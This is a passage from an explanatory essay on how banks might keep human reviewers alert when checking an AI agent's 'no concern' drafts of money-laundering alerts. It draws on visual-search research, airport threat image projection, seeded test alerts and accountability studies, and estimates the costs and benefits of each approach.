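A bank can't realistically use the false feedback in the first row, because that would mean lying to its staff about their performance. The appeal in the last row takes only a few minutes to read, but the volunteers were new to the task and read it just before a single session. Alert reviewers have usually heard why money laundering matters, so another reminder may have less effect on them.

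Extra reward for finding rare targets also helps a little. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, asked people to look for three targets under a time limit. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. A bank that paid reviewers for each escalation leading to a SAR would risk encouraging needless escalations, and whether a SAR is filed is a poor measure of whether the reviewer made the right decision.

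Peltier and Becker looked for people who are naturally good at finding rare targets. They tested 141 students on a letter search, along with memory, attention and personality. Together, the measures explained more than half of the differences in performance when targets were rare, and the best single predictor was how well people did when half the displays contained a target. That would be convenient for a bank, because a test with many true alerts can be much shorter than one in which they are rare. It is unknown whether a test made of alert files would predict performance as well as the letter search did. The better searchers also took longer to say "no", so a bank that selected for this ability and then set tight quotas could lose much of the benefit.

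### Adding targets with known answers

Instead of using bursts, researchers can scatter extra targets throughout the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after each answer. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, an improvement about as large as with a burst, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, detection of ordinary targets rose from 69% to 74%.

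The benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. When people had to find both Ts and Os but all the extra displays contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often but did not look at more items in total, which helps explain why they improved only on that letter. The extra displays also worked without feedback, though only for the letter that appeared in most of them. Becker and colleagues conclude that people search better for whatever they have come to expect.

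False alarms were too rare in these experiments to calculate *d*′ or the criterion. With harder judgments, extra targets may well produce more false alarms, as Chen and Howe's results suggest. They asked whether breast-screening services should replace the second reader with extra images that always show a cancer. The workload would stay the same because each reader would see half as many real images. In their laboratory version, the extra images raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%, and the volunteers knew about them in advance.

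In the first experiment, a letter search, people with the extra images took 22.8 seconds to say "no", compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They probably found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. The result was clearer in a second experiment with imitation tumours, where the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rose and *d*′ was about the same. Chen and Howe therefore decided against recommending a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest advantage for either method.

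### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used a version of this idea, called threat image projection (TIP), for years. TIP usually adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to 1–4% of X-rays, and it supplied the inserted images in the earlier airport studies. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. The system also notifies screeners when they miss a fake.

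Threat image projection (TIP) is a fairly good measure of how well people detect threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million images of fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more of the fake threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests. But screeners detected a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so TIP overstates how well they detect real ones.

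The scores also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 inserted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough to form a first impression or to compare groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

The evidence that TIP improves detection is much weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others that found detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that did not, but the adopters may also have differed in other ways, such as training. At the airport Buser studied, screeners found more of the fakes over the years, but they could have been getting better at finding threats or just more familiar with the pictures.

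The laboratory results also cast some doubt on TIP, because prevalence stays low even with it. At Buser's airport, 2.9% of images contained a fake, and laboratory volunteers miss many targets at about that prevalence. TIP may still help where there would otherwise be almost no targets, as the phone game with extremely rare items suggests.

### Seeded alerts in a bank

A bank could do something similar with seeded alerts, which are test alerts with known right answers. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the AI agent wrote 8,650 "no concern" drafts, of which 100 were wrong. Let *N* be the number of drafts, *T* the number of true alerts among them, and *p* the prevalence the bank wants. The number of true alerts it has to add is

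*n* = (*pN* − *T*) / (1 − *p*)

To raise prevalence from 1.2% to 5%, the bank needs (432.5 − 100) / 0.95 = 350 seeded alerts, or about 4% more files to review. To reach 50%, as in many laboratory bursts, it would need 8,450 seeded alerts, which would nearly double the work.

Seeding adds files to review, and it will also lead reviewers to escalate more harmless alerts because they expect more true ones. The table shows estimates of this second effect from the earlier formula. They assume that *d*′ is 2, that reviewers treat a miss as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, and that they set their criterion as if the seeded alerts were real.

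| Prevalence the reviewer sees | Seeded alerts | Extra files | Real true alerts caught, out of 100 | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0 | 0% | 47 | about 160 |
| 5% | 350 | 4% | 75 | about 800 |
| 10% | 850 | 10% | 85 | about 1,470 |

With 350 seeded alerts, reviewers catch 28 more true alerts, not counting the seeded ones, but make about 635 more needless escalations, or 23 for each extra true alert. FinCEN estimates that deciding whether a case merits a SAR takes 20 minutes, so each extra true alert takes about seven and a half hours of investigators' time. The banks' own survey figures suggest the actual time is much longer.

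If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, seeding does more harm than good for these reviewers, because they already had the best criterion for the real alerts and the fake ones shifted them away from it. Seeding works much better for reviewers who start out too strict. A reviewer who treats the two errors as equally bad would catch only 11 of the 100 true alerts without seeding. With 350 seeded alerts, the same reviewer would catch 32 and make only about 50 more needless escalations. A bank therefore needs to know how strict its reviewers are before it tries to make them less strict. The estimates leave out any benefit from reviewers searching more thoroughly, which could raise *d*′ and make seeding worthwhile even for reviewers with a sensible criterion.

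Seeded alerts would also partly correct the one-sided feedback described earlier. A reviewer handling ten alerts a day would see a seeded one every two or three days. If they missed a quarter of these and the software flagged each miss immediately, they would learn of a miss about every two weeks instead of about once a year.

The bank could use 350 seeded alerts to estimate the group's miss rate fairly well, but it would learn little about individual reviewers. If reviewers missed 30% of the alerts, the margin of error for the group would be about 5 percentage points. With 20 reviewers, each would see only 17 or 18 of the alerts, and the margin for each person would be more than 20 points. One reviewer would need about a year to see 100, so a bank that disciplined people over a few months of results would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

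### Making the fakes believable

Seeded alerts work only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with inserted threats. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was in a bag. Screeners who recognise fakes could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

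Bank files offer many more ways to spot a fake test case than X-rays do. An invented company has no website, no entry in the company register and no past dealings with branch staff. The most careful reviewers would be the hardest to test, because they would search for the name online, as they should, and might guess from the lack of results that the case is a test.

Banks could instead reuse old alerts with known outcomes and change the names and dates, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This keeps the transactions realistic, but some customers would still be recognisable, and the bank would have to keep any SAR linked to the alert confidential. If all the test cases came from past SARs, they would mostly test reviewers on the kinds of laundering they already catch. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little to help them catch the kinds they miss, so the bank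 should include cases first uncovered by the police or a later review.

In a queue of "no concern" drafts, each seeded alert also needs a draft that wrongly clears it. The bank could write that draft itself, but running many test cases through the agent and using those it wrongly clears would be more realistic.

The bank also has to remove seeded alerts as soon as the reviewer decides on them. In the example with 350 seeded alerts, reviewers would escalate about 260. If one reached the investigators, they would waste time on it, and if it went further, the bank could file a SAR on a customer who doesn't exist. The software should give each seeded alert a marker the reviewer can't see and block it from the case system. It should also keep seeded alerts out of the bank's statistics and the records used to train the agent.

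Even a well-run programme can mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners meet threats only through threat image projection (TIP), they may assume a bag is safe once they are told it contains no fake threat. An alert reviewer who escalates an alert and learns that it isn't a test could make the same mistake. The bank should send every such alert for investigation without letting the reviewer withdraw it.

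### Changing when and how reviewers see the draft

A bank may be able to raise prevalence without fake alerts by mixing all 10,000 alerts in one queue and hiding the agent's recommendations until the reviewer has made a first decision. This brings prevalence from 1.2% back up to 5%. On the same assumptions as before, the reviewer would catch 75 of the 100 true alerts that the agent cleared, with the same roughly 800 needless escalations as in the seeded queue. A second reviewer could then check the alerts on which the reviewer and the agent disagreed, about one in twelve of which would be true.

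Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's marks, which gives some support to having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. But the first decision helps only if it still counts afterward, since Al-Bazzaz's radiologists dropped some correct suspicions after seeing the AI's results. The bank should therefore keep the reviewer's first decision on file and, when the reviewer wants to escalate but the agent doesn't, have someone else decide.

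The main drawback is the extra time. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes from the raw records and 10 minutes with a draft. Hiding the draft on all 8,650 alerts would add about 1,440 hours, which removes the time saving the bank bought the agent for. Hiding it on a random tenth would add about 144 hours. That would directly protect only a tenth of the alerts, but it would keep reviewers in practice and show the bank how often they disagree with the agent when they haven't seen its answer. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University on an extreme case, in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them.

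Alternatively, the agent could gather the records and lay out the evidence without recommending anything. Reviewers would still save the time they now spend copying data between systems, without having a verdict to follow. This compromise seems sensible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Highlighting the evidence behind a verdict reduced automation bias among breast radiologists, but they could still see the verdict. The agent's selection of records can also suggest a conclusion, as in the restaurant draft that left out the relative's account.

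A third design shows the agent's warnings and leaves every other alert without a message. Patterson and Kunar's volunteers missed the fewest cancers with this design. But a reviewer would still learn that alerts without a message are usually harmless, and would have no draft when reviewing 8,650 of the 10,000 alerts. The agent would save time only on the alerts it flags, which probably need the most careful reading anyway.

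### Making reviewers answer for their checks

People may also check an AI system's work more carefully if they expect someone to ask about it. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. They studied what they call AI complacency, a tendency to knowingly skip checking an AI system's output. People with little accountability for monitoring were more complacent, and as a result more likely to confirm wrong output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse, which is a concern for banks with a backlog.

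Kunz and Le, summarizing the research, report that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for outcomes than when they were accountable for following procedure. People accountable for procedure may complete the required steps and assume that the AI has handled the rest. Much of the accountability in alert review is for procedure, because a bank can easily check that a reviewer filled in the form but rarely learns whether closing an alert was right. Seeded alerts would give the bank outcomes to hold reviewers accountable for. The bank would also have to count needless escalations, or reviewers could protect themselves by escalating everything.

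Being observed reduces misses slightly. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) told students that a stranger would later analyse recordings of them doing the task. At a prevalence of 2%, they missed 30.7% of targets when filmed and 33.4% when not. Filming slightly lowered their criterion for reporting a target but did not shrink the effect of prevalence. Installing cameras would be hard to justify for such a small gain, especially as staff might object.

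In a Wolters Kluwer survey reported by American Banker, 34% of 230 US bank professionals named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests planting errors in AI output and sharing the detection rates anonymously with the team. Coney also recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes, and asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check.

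Of these suggestions, planted errors have the most evidence, from TIP and the laboratory experiments. Rotation might bring in a fresh reviewer, but that person might not know the customers. The weekly skeptic could backfire. Le and Kunz found that complacent people were less willing to check AI output when their tasks depended heavily on colleagues, perhaps because they assumed that someone else would catch the errors. Reviewers may likewise check less carefully if one person is the official skeptic.

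### Raising prevalence at the source

Seeding leaves all the harmless alerts in the queue. A bank could instead remove some of them with better monitoring rules or software that closes the least suspicious alerts. Reviewers would then have fewer alerts to read, and a larger share of them would be true.

Suppose software closes the 5,000 least suspicious of the 10,000 alerts, and 10 of those are true. The prevalence among the rest is 9.8%. Reviewers with a *d*′ of 2 who treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm would miss 124 true alerts without the software or an agent. With the software, they would miss 73, for a total of 83 including the 10 it closed, and they would read half as many alerts. But if the software closes 60 true alerts, the total rises to 132. The break-even point is a little over 50 true alerts, or about 1% of the alerts the software closes.

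This estimate, like the earlier ones for the agent, assumes that the reviewer and the software judge independently. If both rely on the same evidence, the software will mostly close alerts that the reviewer would have closed correctly anyway. The bank would save time but catch few additional true alerts. Judging by Fleck and Mitroff's results, the low-prevalence effect would also persist at a prevalence of about 10%.

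If a bank only raises its alert threshold, it gets fewer false positives but misses more laundering. A model that separates suspicious from harmless activity more accurately can reduce both. OCBC's new model may have done this, though it still left some known mules out of the analysts' queue.

Having software close alerts creates a different kind of risk from having people close them. A reviewer's misses are partly random, so a launderer who triggers five alerts has several chances of being caught. Software with a bad rule will close all five for the same reason, along with every similar alert on other customers. A random check is unlikely to reveal this quickly, because if 10 of 5,000 alerts are true, a checker would have to read about 500 files to find one.

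The bank can make better use of its checks by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where true alerts are likely to be most common. It can also run seeded alerts through the software, which takes no reviewer time. This would test how the software handles known kinds of laundering, but the software could still miss a scheme that nobody thought to include in the test.
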